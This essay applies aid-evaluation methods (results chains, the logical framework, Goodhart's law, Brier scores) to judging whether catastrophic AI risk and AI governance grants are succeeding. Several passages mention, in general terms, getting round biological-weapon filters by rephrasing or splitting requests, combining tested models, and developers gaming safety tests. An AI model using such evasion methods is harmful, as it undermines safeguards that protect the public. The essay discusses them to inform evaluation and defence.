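# Measuring whether catastrophic AI risk is falling: lessons from aid evaluation

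## What it would mean for AI risk to fall

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death or an irreversible loss of human control, either because people misuse it or because of how the system behaves. Charities, companies and governments spend money to reduce that chance, and by most counts they do more every year, but it is much harder to tell whether the chance is falling. Development aid has had the same problem since the 1960s. A donor can count the wells it dug and the teachers it trained and still not know whether anyone is better off. Aid agencies and their evaluators have a long record of which measures worked and which were misleading, and much of it applies to AI.

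The activity is easy to document. The number of people working full-time on AI safety rose from roughly 400 in 2022 to roughly 1,100 in 2025. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, is funded by a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) estimated the next wave of such funding at $40 billion a year, dependent on two stock-market listings. The European Union's AI Act came into force in 2024, and South Korea and California have also passed AI laws. A dozen AI developers have published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities a company will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them.

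None of this shows that the risk is falling, and expert reviews of the evidence do not claim it is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is too early to assess in detail how the new laws will affect risk. The effect of the company frameworks is also uncertain, partly because there is no standard outside audit. A November 2025 update to the previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), recorded better techniques for training safer models and monitoring their outputs, but it was often uncertain how well these techniques prevent harm.

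Whether AI risk is falling depends partly on what counts as a catastrophe. In the first version of its safety framework, in 2023, the AI company Anthropic set the threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, objected that the company gave no rigorous justification for those numbers, and that a developer who wanted a lower risk rating could argue for a higher death threshold. The word "directly" also excludes indirect harms, such as an arms race over AI that ends in a war. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, counts only an irreversible loss of human control. The definition affects whether measured risk rises or falls, because different risks can move in opposite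 directions. Better filters could make it harder to get help with a biological weapon in the same year that more autonomous models make it easier to lose control.

### From money to fewer catastrophes

Aid evaluators call the path from money to benefit a results chain. *Impact by Design* (2023), a toolkit from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines it as the causal sequence from inputs through activities, outputs and outcomes to impact. The idea draws heavily on the logical framework, a planning matrix that the US aid agency USAID developed in the 1960s. The farming example in the table follows INTRAC's *Outcomes Outputs and Impact* (2024), a guide for people who monitor aid projects. The AI example is a filter that a company builds to block requests for help with biological weapons.

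| Level | What it covers | Farming project | Filter against weapons requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Money, people and materials | A grant, seed, trainers | A budget, engineers, computing power |
| Activities | What the staff do | Handing out seed, running courses | Building the filter, attacking it to find holes |
| Outputs | What the work directly produces | Farmers with seed and training | A working filter, a published test of it |
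| Outcomes | Short- and medium-term effects of the outputs | Farmers plant, harvest, and eat or sell the crop | Would-be attackers get less useful help, and an attack becomes harder |
| Impact | The final benefit | A better standard of living for the families | A lower chance of catastrophe |

A project's staff control the top three rows of this table but little below them. OECD/IsDB's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) includes this control in its definition of outputs, so the team that does the work can take credit for them. This largely explains why progress reports contain so many outputs. An agency can keep a promise to train 5,000 farmers because training, unlike rain, is within its control.

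Each step down the table rests on an assumption that can fail. Farmers short of food may eat the seed, or they may plant it and find that prices collapse when everyone sells their harvest at once. A determined user can get around the filter by rephrasing the request, breaking it into harmless-looking pieces, or switching to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Developers can protect such models only up to a point. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the success rate of attacks on safeguards has been falling but is still relatively high. Even a perfect filter lowers the chance of catastrophe only if the AI's help was what the attackers lacked. If they are stopped because they cannot obtain a pathogen or run a laboratory, the filter is an output with almost no impact.

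### Lower than last year, or lower than otherwise

"The risk is falling" can mean that the risk is lower than it was last year, or that it is lower than it would have been without the safety work. Evaluators call the situation without the work the counterfactual. People confuse these two claims, and for AI one can easily be true while the other is false.

Safety research can succeed while the risk of catastrophe rises. In an invented example, this year's models carry a 2 percent chance of catastrophe a year, and next year's more capable models would carry 6 percent with the same precautions. Safety researchers find methods that halve the danger of any given model, so next year's actual figure is 3 percent. That is half what it would have been without the research, as the funders hoped, but 1.5 times this year's risk.

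A before-and-after comparison can also make a safety programme look more effective than it was. Suppose a chip shortage delays the new models, and the old ones become a little safer because their users learn to handle them. The risk falls to 1.5 percent, and the comparison makes the safety programme look effective even though it had no part in the fall.

How much the two comparisons disagree depends on the level of the results chain. ECG's *A Note on "Impact" and "Impact Evaluation" in the Public Sector GPS*, guidance for evaluators of public-sector aid projects, explains why. Close to the outputs, the situation before the project is a good stand-in for the counterfactual. If nobody in the village knew how to grow the new crop last year, nobody would know this year without the course. Higher up, outside influences matter more, so it is harder to work out what would have happened without the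 project. Catastrophic risk is at the top of its chain, and the main outside influence on it, model capability, changes from month to month.

The invented example also assumes that safety research halves the danger. As Gan points out, no one has measured how much protection a month of such research provides, so both the 6 percent and the reduction credited to the research are guesses.

Which meaning matters depends on who is asking. A funder choosing between two grants needs the counterfactual, because a grant can only change risk relative to what would have happened without it. A government deciding whether companies should develop the next generation of models needs the actual level of risk, since a 3 percent annual risk isn't acceptable just because it might have been 6 percent.

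### What years without a catastrophe can show

To talk about the level at all, it helps to have a unit. The hazard rate is the chance, per month or per year, that the catastrophe strikes now if the world has escaped it so far. To cover a longer period, add up the hazards of all the months or years in it. Call that sum the cumulative hazard, H. Then

probability of catastrophe in the period = 1 − exp(−H)

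The exponential comes from multiplying the chances of surviving each very short stretch of time. Each chance is 1 minus the hazard in that stretch, and their product comes to exp(−H).

Gan works through the case of 1 percent a month, which is close to a limit that the forecasting group AI Futures Project has suggested for each frontier company. Over a year, H is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because a later month adds risk only if no catastrophe has happened in the earlier ones. If the hazard stays the same for ten years, H is 1.2 and the probability is about 70 percent.

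The hazard rate can fall without lowering the total risk. If the monthly hazard halves to 0.5 percent but exposure lasts two years, H is again 0.12, and the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is still 11 percent.

The most obvious evidence is that no catastrophe has happened, but a few quiet years are weak evidence that the hazard is low. Suppose three years pass without a catastrophe, and one person thinks the hazard is 0.10 a year while another thinks it is 0.05. The probability of three quiet years is exp(−0.30), or 0.74, at the higher rate and exp(−0.15), or 0.86, at the lower one. Both people expected quiet years, so the evidence favours the lower rate by a factor of only 0.86 / 0.74, or about 1.16. Someone who began at even odds between the two rates would end up about 54 percent confident in the lower one. Favouring it by a factor of 20 would take about sixty quiet years,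 with the rate constant throughout.

A period without catastrophes is even weaker evidence about whether risk is rising or falling. Suppose six years pass without a catastrophe. If the annual hazard was 0.10 for the first three years and 0.05 for the last three, the probability of that record is exp(−0.45), or 0.64. The probability is the same if the hazard was 0.05 first and then rose to 0.10, so we cannot tell from the record whether the risk halved or doubled.

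Catastrophic AI risk is harder to measure than most of the outcomes aid programmes target. The staff of a vaccination campaign can compare thousands of child deaths in one year with thousands in another, and a real improvement will show up in the count. An irreversible loss of human control happens at most once, and measuring it then would be too late to be useful.

### Proxies and how they fail

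So any claim that the risk is falling has to rest on observable proxies, as is normal in social measurement. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* describes an indicator, strictly speaking, as a set of statistics that stands in for something nobody can measure directly. The OECD/IsDB glossary warns that even an accurate indicator is always approximate and needs interpretation.

Kasirzadeh reads Anthropic's framework this way, with catastrophic risk as the hidden quantity. The observable evidence includes the model's scores on dangerous tasks and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The company uses this evidence to assign the model a safety level. The level is reliable if different assessors would arrive at it, and valid if it reflects the actual danger. Reliability is easier to achieve than validity, and ten assessors could agree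 on a level and all be wrong about how dangerous the model is.

Proxies also tend to get worse once people start to use them. The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed this in monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply, because it had moved fairly predictably with the rest of the economy, but the relationships then broke down. In a later account, which a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart recalled that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. This led him to write, as a throwaway joke in "Problems of Monetary Management", a paper for a 1975 conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia, the law that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

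The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point in the mid-1970s, in a paper on assessing planned social change. Campbell's law holds that the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the number, and the more the number will distort the process it is meant to monitor. The claim about distorting the process goes further than Goodhart. One of Campbell's cases concerned police departments under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solve. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to many other unsolved burglaries, since every confession improved the rate, and some burglars may well have confessed to crimes they did not commit. As a result, the clearance rate lost much of its meaning, and the courts handed out worse justice.

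An indicator can be gamed in two ways, which need different remedies. One is false reporting, where the number is wrong. Some police officers, for example, did not record complaints until they had solved them. An AI developer could similarly run ten safety tests and publish only the eight that went well. An outsider with access to the full records can catch this.

The other is effort that shifts to whatever gets counted. In an experiment in Texarkana in the United States, private contractors taught struggling pupils and earned more when the pupils' test scores rose, so the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. The scores accurately recorded the children's answers but no longer measured much of what they had learned. A developer could likewise train a model to refuse the exact requests in a well-known public test. The score would rise and an auditor would find nothing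 false in it, but an attacker who worded the request differently would be as likely to succeed as before. Test questions that the developer has never seen would expose the problem. Shifting effort is desirable when the thing being counted is what actually protects people.

Some proxies were never valid. They have little to do with the risk, even if nobody lies about them or games them. Neither Goodhart's law nor Campbell's covers this case, since both describe what pressure does to a measure that used to work. The number of safety papers published in a year is probably one such proxy. Safety tests of one model at a time could be a less obvious one. Kasirzadeh raises a scenario in which attackers combine several models, each of which has passed its safety tests, and get something no single model would give them. Tests of individual models could be honest and impossible to game and still miss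 that threat completely.

An invalid proxy has to be checked against what it stands for, and auditors and new test questions do not help with that. An aid agency can occasionally make this comparison by returning to villages to measure harvests and incomes. With AI, the final outcome cannot be observed, so the proxy has to be compared with an earlier outcome, for instance by checking whether the models that score well on a safeguard test are also the ones that skilled attackers take longest to break.

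## The logical framework at USAID

The results chain used in aid took much of its present form from a review that USAID commissioned in 1969. The agency had no systematic way to compare a project's results with its planners' intentions. *The Logical Framework* (1979), a guide for managers by the consulting firm Practical Concepts Incorporated, describes the three faults the firm found during its review.

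Planning was too vague. Projects had several objectives that were not clearly linked to their activities, and nobody had described what success would look like, so evaluators had nothing to compare the results with. Responsibility was also unclear. Managers justified their projects by the final benefits but did not want to be held responsible for them, because too much was outside their control. They struggled to say which results they should be responsible for instead, and ended up accepting responsibility for none. Evaluation had also become adversarial. Without agreed targets, evaluators judged projects by their own ideas of good and bad, and people argued about the findings instead of improving the projects.

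AI safety could easily have the same problem of unclear responsibility. An organisation that raises money to lower the chance of catastrophe can't sensibly promise that it will fall, so it has to find something else to be accountable for.

The consultants' remedy was the logical framework, or logframe, a one-page matrix with four rows and four columns. Its main designers, Leon Rosenberg and Lawrence Posner, drew on the management of early satellite launches and the Polaris submarine. USAID tested the matrix in 1970 and used it in 30 country programmes during 1970 and 1971. *The Logical Framework* (MacArthur, 1993) reports that technical assistance projects needed a logframe before they could go for final approval from 1971, and that every type of USAID project needed one from 1974.

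Staff from other agencies attended USAID's evaluation courses and took the logframe back to their own agencies. Canada's aid agency tested it in 1974 and decided a year later to use it worldwide, and Britain followed in the mid-1980s. The World Bank resisted for years because it feared the logframe would become a rigid formula that restricted thinking. Gasper (2000) reports in *Logical Frameworks* that the Bank and Sweden both adopted it in the mid-1990s. By 2000 nearly all aid funders used it, and most of them required it from the organisations they paid.

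### Inside the matrix

The rows are levels of objectives. From the bottom up, USAID called them inputs, outputs, purpose and goal. Other donors changed the terms. INTRAC's *The logical framework* (2015) matches USAID's purpose to what Britain's aid ministry called the outcome, and USAID's goal to what it called the impact. In the original matrix, the inputs row also covers activities, which later versions often put in a separate row.

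The columns hold the objective, the indicators that would show it had been reached, the means of verification (where the data will come from) and the assumptions. The manual's main example is a rice project, shown here slightly shortened. A rai is a Thai unit of land, and seven rai are a little over a hectare.

| Level | Objective | Indicators | Means of verification | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
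| Goal (impact) | Small farmers in the north-east earn more | Their income rises from 70 to 110 baht a year between 1976 and 1978 | Sales and price figures, tax figures, farm advisers' reports | Inflation stays at or below 12 percent a year |
| Purpose (outcome) | Small farmers grow more rice | 30,000 farmers with seven rai or less raise yields by 50 percent between October 1976 and October 1978, with no loss of quality | Harvest records, surveys, expert review | The rice price stays above a set floor; the market absorbs the extra rice; none spoils in storage |
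| Outputs | A working system for distributing seed and fertiliser, trained farmers, a working credit system | Ten distribution centres and 35,000 trained farmers by December 1978; 98 percent of the trained farmers use the new techniques properly | Project records, advisers' reports, spot checks | Ten inches of rain fall between May and October; soya seed stays at its 1976 price, so farmers don't switch crops |
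| Inputs | Staff, money, storage buildings, training courses | Staff time and spending on each activity | Project records | Farmers will accept new methods; the project can recruit 150 advisers locally |

The assumptions in each row are the outside conditions for getting from that row to the one above. If the project trains the farmers and distributes the seed, and if the rain falls and soya prices stay too low for farmers to switch crops, then the farmers will grow more rice. The goal has no row above it, so its assumptions concern whether the benefit lasts. Practical Concepts Incorporated treated every link between rows as a hypothesis about cause and effect that could turn out false. The manual gives the everyday example that a person who catches the eight o'clock bus will be at work on time, provided that the bus doesn't break down and the traffic is normal.

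The hypotheses become less certain towards the top of the framework, and this was the basis for dividing responsibility. A manager with enough money and staff can be expected to deliver the outputs, and must explain any failure to do so. The manager is responsible only for doing what a reasonable person would do to achieve the purpose. If the farmers attend the courses but the rains fail, the manager is not at fault. But a manager who sees that the outputs are having no effect must tell their superiors, even if they then close the project.

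A good indicator includes a quantity, a quality and a date. "Farmers increase rice yields" has none of these, so a 2 percent rise on one farm would satisfy it. The indicators for a project's purpose also have to be chosen so that, if all of them are met, the only plausible explanation is that the project achieved its purpose.

Each level also needs its own evidence. The manual lists citing an output as proof of the purpose among the most common weaknesses. People pointed to a new school and its trained teachers as proof that education had improved, or to a fine clinic as proof that people were getting health care. A related error was to define the purpose as the sum of the outputs. If the outputs are that farmers use fertiliser and plant better seed, and the purpose is that they "use modern farming methods", then achieving the outputs achieves the purpose by definition, and the plan contains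 no prediction about what the outputs will lead to.

Even the rice example has mistakes. The farmers' yields are due to rise by October 1978, but the project has until December 1978 to train them. The indicator about the 98 percent who use the new techniques is in the row for which the manager is responsible, but it measures what farmers do, which a manager can't guarantee. Gasper found that in practice, too, outputs were rarely under a project's full control, and users could not reliably tell an output from a purpose.

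The manual's best advice is on what to do with an assumption after writing it down. "Adequate rainfall" is too vague to check, so the planners find out how much rain the crop needs and in which months, then look at the rainfall records. If June and July were too dry in eight of the last twenty years, the assumption is not safe. The planners can add irrigation to the project, ask another project to build it, accept a smaller harvest, or drop the project and spend the money elsewhere.

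### A matrix for testing AI safeguards

The same format works for AI. Suppose a government institute tests whether AI companies' safeguards stop people from getting help with biological weapons. The UK's AI Security Institute does this kind of work, but the programme below and all its figures are invented.

| Level | Objective | Indicators | Means of verification | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
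| Goal (impact) | A lower chance that someone causes mass death with a biological weapon made with AI's help | Specialists' estimates of that chance fall between 2026 and 2029 | A yearly survey of the same biosecurity specialists | New models don't undo the gain |
| Purpose (outcome) | Would-be attackers get less useful help from the tested companies' models | By December 2028 skilled outsiders need ten times as many hours as in 2026 to get full answers to dangerous questions, and the models refuse no more harmless biology questions than before | A separate team that the institute does not pay, with questions the companies have never seen | Weaker-protected models do not supply the same help; AI help was what the attackers lacked |
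| Outputs | Safeguard tests, and reports to the companies on the holes | The institute tests 12 models before release by June 2028; companies can reproduce 95 percent of the attacks it reports | The institute's records, written replies from the companies | Companies fix what the testers find; the fixes also stop reworded requests |
| Inputs | Biologists, security testers, secure computers | 30 specialists and £20 million over two years | Accounts and staff records | Companies give the testers access early enough; the institute can hire the specialists |

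The institute's director can promise that the 12 tests will be run but not that the repairs will be made, and has even less influence over models from companies that never agreed to a test.

Rough numbers show how much depends on the last column. Suppose the institute has a 95 percent chance of delivering its outputs. Given that it does, there is an 80 percent chance that companies fix what it finds, and then a 60 percent chance that the fixes hold up against reworded requests. After that comes a 30 percent chance that no weaker-protected model supplies the same help, and a 50 percent chance that AI help was what the attackers lacked. All of this has to go right for the programme to work as planned:

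0.95 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.07

An institute certain to deliver its outputs would still have only about a 7 percent chance of success. If the chance that weaker-protected models do not supply the help rose from 30 to 60 percent, the chance of success would rise to about 14 percent. Most of the uncertainty is therefore in assumptions about what other people do, and more tests would barely reduce it. Practical Concepts Incorporated had no formula for combining assumptions, but it also warned that a project can be unlikely to succeed even when each of its several assumptions looks fairly likely.

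The multiplication is too harsh in one respect, because it treats each assumption as all or nothing. An attacker who tries only the best-known chatbot would still meet the better safeguards, even if a more determined one could download an unprotected model. A 7 percent chance may also be worth funding when the harm at stake is mass death, but a funder can't judge that from the number of models tested.

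The institute could treat the assumption about less protected models as the rice planners treated the rain. It could ask the best open-weight models the same dangerous questions and see whether they answer. If they do, the assumption is already false, and the institute has much the same choices as the planners had for the dry fields. It could extend its work to those models, or another programme could guard a different step, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. The institute could also lower its aim to delaying attackers until open-weight models catch up, or it could stop and free the money for something else.

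### What went wrong in practice

Most of the evidence about how the logframe was used comes from the people who had to fill it in. For *The use and abuse of the logical framework approach*, a study for the Swedish aid agency Sida, Bakewell and Garbutt (2005) collected replies from 18 organisations and interviewed some of them by telephone. They relied heavily on their own contacts and spoke only to headquarters staff, so they probably heard less from field workers, who seemed to like the tool least.

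Many organisations filled in the boxes to get funding. According to Gasper, an official at the British aid ministry admitted in 1994 that staff there had done this "usually at the last minute, to secure funding". By then the project already had a design, so the matrix could only make it look logical. Gasper called the result the "logic-less frame", as cited in Fushimi (2018), *The Puzzle of the Universal Utilization of the Logical Framework Approach*, a literature review for Japan's aid agency JICA. In one case from the Sida study, an NGO sent its Latin American partners a complex spreadsheet of indicators to choose from. Some partners hired consultants to complete it, guessing correctly that the NGO would never manage to use all the information.

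Other organisations took the matrix so seriously that they could not change it, a problem Gasper calls the "lock-frame". One NGO's Central American partner had promised in its logframe to put up a building so that a social business could expand. The business turned out to be losing money, but the partner still felt bound to build, and eventually begged the NGO for permission to postpone. Bakewell and Garbutt found that consultation made the problem worse, because once villagers, staff and officials had spent months negotiating a plan, nobody wanted to reopen it. USAID had the same difficulty on a larger scale. According to MacArthur, an internal review of 263 project evaluations in 1984 found many cases where the original assumptions had become irrelevant after a few years and nobody had changed them.

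Leaving the matrix unchanged would do more damage in AI than in rice farming. Rainfall in a district varies around an average that planners can look up. The assumption about models with weaker protections could be true when the institute signs its agreements, but a single release could make it false a few months later.

The matrix also has no place for unplanned effects. Bakewell and Garbutt describe an education project whose most striking successes were very hard to report because they came in areas outside its plan. Harmful side effects are as easy to miss, and even foreseeable ones tend to be left out because the objectives column contains only what the planners want. The AI institute's matrix includes one measure of a side effect, the number of harmless biology questions that the models refuse. It doesn't measure whether a company uses a good test result to justify releasing a more dangerous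 model, or whether an attacker learns from a published report which tricks nearly worked.

At the upper levels of the framework, projects often took credit for changes they had little to do with. Gasper mentions a USAID-funded manpower planning project in Jamaica that used the national unemployment rate as the indicator for its goal, although far stronger forces than one project move that rate. He would have tracked the employment of the people the project dealt with and compared it with that of similar people it had not reached.

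Neglecting the assumptions was the most damaging failure, because that is where the uncertainty is. One respondent in the Sida study called them the most important part of the matrix and said that people almost always analysed the risks poorly. The assumptions are in the last column, and Gasper thinks that most people were tired by the time they reached it, after struggling with the indicators. Some wrote "proper implementation", and some left the cells empty. Bakewell and Garbutt suspect that applicants also feared a frank analysis would make the project look risky to donors and cost them the grant. An AI safety group that wrote "7 percent" on its application might have the same worry.

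USAID's *The Logical Framework Modifications Based on Experience*, written after two years of use, offered planners an extra, optional column for checking whether each assumption was valid, how much it mattered and whether it had changed. Gasper would go further and move the assumptions to the front of the matrix, though he expects more benefit from giving a motivated group the job of checking them.

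### Is something better than nothing?

Defenders of the logframe say that the planning it replaced was worse. Before it, a project's objectives were often scattered through a long document, and some planners had hardly considered how their activities would lead to the changes they wanted. Several people told Bakewell and Garbutt that filling in the matrix stopped woolly thinking. Even an empty assumptions column is useful, because it shows readers that nobody has thought about the risks. In the 1990s, social planners at the British aid ministry used that column to raise questions about how people would behave, which engineers and economists had been able to ignore.

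The defence holds only if people use the matrix while they can still change the project. MacArthur reports that Basil Cracknell, who reviewed the British ministry's first year with the logframe, thought staff who merely completed it at the end would do better to discard it. Gasper accepts that something is better than nothing, but only if it is good and people use it sensibly. Neither side has strong evidence, although the logframe was meant to make aid easier to evaluate. Both rely mainly on the opinions of users and officials, not on comparisons between projects that had a logframe and similar ones that did not.

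Fushimi suggests a less flattering reason why agencies keep the logframe: a neat chain from budget to benefit reassures taxpayers and ministers, whether or not it helps the project. Staff can show the matrix to funders while quietly working more flexibly. Fushimi draws this explanation from sociological theory and says it still needs testing, but it fits what some NGOs told the Sida study about preparing logframes only for donors. If Fushimi is right, funders learn little from the matrix about what the project is doing.

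Germany made the most serious attempt to fix the logical framework. Its technical cooperation agency, GTZ, introduced a revised method called ZOPP, from the German for "objectives-oriented project planning", in 1983 and made it compulsory in 1986. ZOPP added several steps before the matrix. In a workshop with an outside moderator, participants identified who had a stake in the problem, drew a tree of its causes and effects, turned the problems into objectives, and compared ways of reaching them. They then filled in the matrix and examined its assumptions. If an assumption was a "killer factor", meaning that it was necessary but very unlikely to hold, they were supposed to redesign the project or drop it.

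ZOPP addressed the problem of staff filling in the matrix after every decision had been made. Many users said it gave them clearer objectives and made planning more open. But the pressures around the matrix stayed the same. Gasper found that staff often skipped the stakeholder analysis or ignored its results. For a long time, only GTZ's headquarters took part in the vital first workshop. The finished plans became as rigid as the old ones, because changing them meant admitting a mistake and going back to superiors for approval. Local organisations usually dropped the method when the German money and staff left.

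GTZ relaunched ZOPP in 1996 and 1997 as one planning tool among many. The new version distinguished a service becoming available from people using it, which earlier matrices had often failed to do. The AI institute likewise needs to count a report delivered to a company as an output, but not a repaired safeguard. GTZ also considered limiting the compulsory plan to strategic goals and a ceiling on inputs, and leaving as much of the rest as possible to the people carrying out the project.

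## Monitoring grants in AI governance

Aid agencies made their planning matrix compulsory and later had to loosen it. Private donors to AI governance, which is work on the laws and company policies that AI developers have to follow, have mostly made the opposite mistake and asked their grantees for very little. In August 2026 Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, proposed that the donor and grantee agree in writing on a few outcomes before the donor pays anything, and that the grantee put a probability on each. Once a year they would mark which outcomes had happened, keeping the failures on the list.

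Lewars has a commercial interest because he runs Ultra Philanthropy, an advisory firm that draws up such plans, and he recommends that most donors who give over $1 million a year pay for specialist help. His evidence is suggestive but limited. One grantee cited its 20 policy recommendations to a client of his as a success. The client learned only by asking that just four of them, or 20 percent, had led to even partial action, though that may be a good rate, as Lewars accepts.

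He also cites Future Matters, a Berlin think tank, which found that 13 of 22 major donors who "earn to give" (work in well-paid jobs in order to donate) could not tell whether AI governance work achieves anything. Six of the 22 worked at frontier AI companies, and four of those six were among the 13. The sample is small, and donors' uncertainty isn't evidence that the work fails. Future Matters attributes this uncertainty to results that outsiders find hard to see. It also has a stake in how donors view the field, since it received a $301,600 grant from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. Lewars blames donors more, arguing that they could see more if they asked better questions before giving.

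Donors also tend to monitor grants most closely when they have the least to learn from them. Charities that hand out bed nets count them carefully, although the evidence for nets is already strong, while many policy groups choose what to report. Even GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for its rigour, began systematic reviews of its past grants only in 2025. It found that some grants had done much better than GiveWell had predicted and some had done worse.

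Lewars's main example is a plan that his firm and an American climate group wrote in 2025. The group gave itself a 25 percent chance of protecting a loan subsidy at the Department of Energy, a 60 percent chance of keeping tax credits for advanced geothermal and nuclear power until at least 2029, and a 65 percent chance of getting a bipartisan permitting bill through the Congress that sits until January 2027. Had it promised 50 meetings with lawmakers instead, it could have kept that promise whatever Congress did. The group also gave itself a 75 percent chance of laying the groundwork for the next Congress if the permitting bill fails, but this forecast is much weaker because the group could probably claim to have done so after any defeat.

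### Sorting an annual report

GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows what a donor can learn without such a plan. GovAI is a research group in London that studies AI policy and trains people for jobs in the field. Its report has a broader purpose than monitoring. It lists GovAI's publications under the heading "Outputs". The table sorts some of the report's contents by level of the results chain.

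| Level | What GovAI reported for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Spending of $11.9 million, almost double the year before; 40 full-time staff at the end of the year |
| Activities | Events in London and Paris; comments on AI companies' safety frameworks; advice to officials in Britain, the EU and the US |
| Outputs | 28 papers and reports and 8 shorter pieces that its researchers wrote or helped to write; 81 people on three-month fellowships; 16 people who finished a policy course |
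| Outcomes | About 60 percent of former fellows in a longer-term AI governance job a year after the fellowship; alumni now at the UK AI Security Institute, the US Senate and Google DeepMind |

Even a headcount needs a definition. The director's introduction gives 74 fellows for the year and the training chapter gives 81, so whether a target of 80 was met would depend on which figure is used.

The 60 percent is the most informative number in the table because it concerns what people did after they left. GovAI also accounts for the others, who mostly went into graduate study, temporary jobs or other fields. But the fellowships drew 18,000 applications in 2025, more than 200 for each place, and people who win a place against such competition might well have found a job in AI governance anyway. A fairer test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, looking at how many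 in each group work in the field a year later. GovAI has built its first full database of its alumni's careers, which would supply the data on fellows.

A job in government doesn't guarantee influence, either. In one case raised in discussion of Lewars's proposal, an organisation reported that someone it had placed had written the memo on an AI safety decision for the US National Security Council. About a week before that report, the administration had ignored the memo and done the opposite.

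Some items are hard to classify as outputs or outcomes. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, which sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. The post gave him access to the decision. The outcomes would be a passage in the code that he improved, and then a change in how a company behaves because of it. GovAI's researchers also proposed STREAM, a standard for how developers report tests of their models' chemical and biological abilities. The proposal is an output, and the outcome is developers following it.

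GovAI also published its plans for 2026: around 100 fellows, 18 to 20 year-long visiting researchers, a research team 25 to 50 percent larger, and two more rounds of the policy course. A donor could easily score these, but they are all inputs or outputs, and the organisation largely controls them. Under Lewars's scheme the list might also include a line such as "three frontier developers follow STREAM in a published report by December 2026: 40 percent". (The line and its figure are invented.)

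### Scoring the probabilities

Lewars wants donors to judge grantees on calibration, meaning that things they call 30 percent likely should happen about 30 percent of the time. He gives no formula, but weather forecasters have used one since 1950, when the American meteorologist Glenn Brier published it. For each target, take the stated probability p and the result o, which is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not. Then

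Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A score of 0 is perfect, and a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. The formula suits policy targets because most resolve within a year or two, unlike forecasts of catastrophe. In this invented example, two groups work on the same five targets and assign them different probabilities.

| Target | Result | Confident group | Penalty | Cautious group | Penalty |
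|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A US state requires developers to report serious incidents | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| A regulator adopts the group's definition of a frontier model | No | 80% | 0.64 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Two developers commission outside audits | No | 90% | 0.81 | 20% | 0.04 |
| A parliamentary committee endorses the group's proposal | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| A national licensing law passes | No | 70% | 0.49 | 10% | 0.01 |
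| **Brier score** | | | **0.39** | | **0.08** |

Two of the five targets were met, so a donor who only counted successes would rate the groups equally. But the confident group's probabilities implied 4.2 successes, and the cautious group's implied 1.9. Forecasting 50 percent for every target would give a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. The confident group scored worse than that, so the donor would have done better to ignore its forecasts.

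Bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the confident group's failures. If its probabilities had been right and the targets independent of each other, three or more of the five would have failed only about 3 percent of the time. But targets are often linked, since one election can block several bills at once, so a run of failures is weaker evidence that the group was overconfident. Milder exaggeration is also hard to catch. A group that says 60 percent when the true probability is 40 percent adds only 0.04 to its average penalty, too little to detect from five targets a year.

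The score does nothing to stop a grantee from choosing easy targets. Suppose the true chance of success is q and the grantee states p. The penalty it can expect is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the penalty for misstating the chance, and it is zero if the grantee is honest. The second depends only on which target the grantee picked. An honest group with a 25 percent chance of changing a law has an expected penalty of 0.19, while one with a 95 percent chance of publishing ten reports has an expected penalty of 0.05. Ranking grantees by Brier score would therefore reward the second group for choosing an easier target. Very unlikely targets lower the penalty even further. A bill with a 2 percent chance of passing carries an expected penalty of 0.02, so a group could improve its average by adding a dozen such bills.

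If a grantee proposes a target it has a 95 percent chance of meeting, Lewars asks before the grant starts whether the target matters. Sometimes it does, and he would be happy with an 85 percent chance of getting oral rehydration solution to 10,000 people. This is a judgement about value, which the score does not measure. At least one large AI safety donor has apparently tried to include value by estimating how much good a group's laws would do if they passed and how close they came to passing. An advocacy group that this donor and others declined to fund did not understand why the method counted against it, since its bills were unlikely to pass but would have done more good than most.

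Another option is to have an outside forecaster put probabilities on the same targets and give the grantee credit only for predicting more accurately. This removes the reward for easy targets, since both would give a near-certainty 95 percent and the grantee would get no credit. But it still tests only how well the grantee predicts events. A group that gives a bill a 20 percent chance and then does nothing while it fails receives a penalty of only 0.04 (0.2 squared).

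### The objection from aid

Results-based management means running an organisation by setting targets for results and reporting against them. Aid agencies have done it for decades, and some of the people who ran them think it distorted what they chose to fund. Andrew Natsios, who headed USAID from 2001 to 2006, argued in *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* (2010) that auditors, budget officials and congressional overseers wanted figures they could check, and that this pushed the agency towards programmes that could supply them. Staff who hand out medicine can report a number every month, but building a health ministry that can run its own clinics may take more than a decade, with little to count along the way. Natsios concluded that the more a programme transforms a country, the harder it is to measure precisely.

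Natsios's claim is too strong as a general law. Smallpox eradication was highly measurable, and its benefit was permanent. He also argued from his own experience and did not compare projects statistically.

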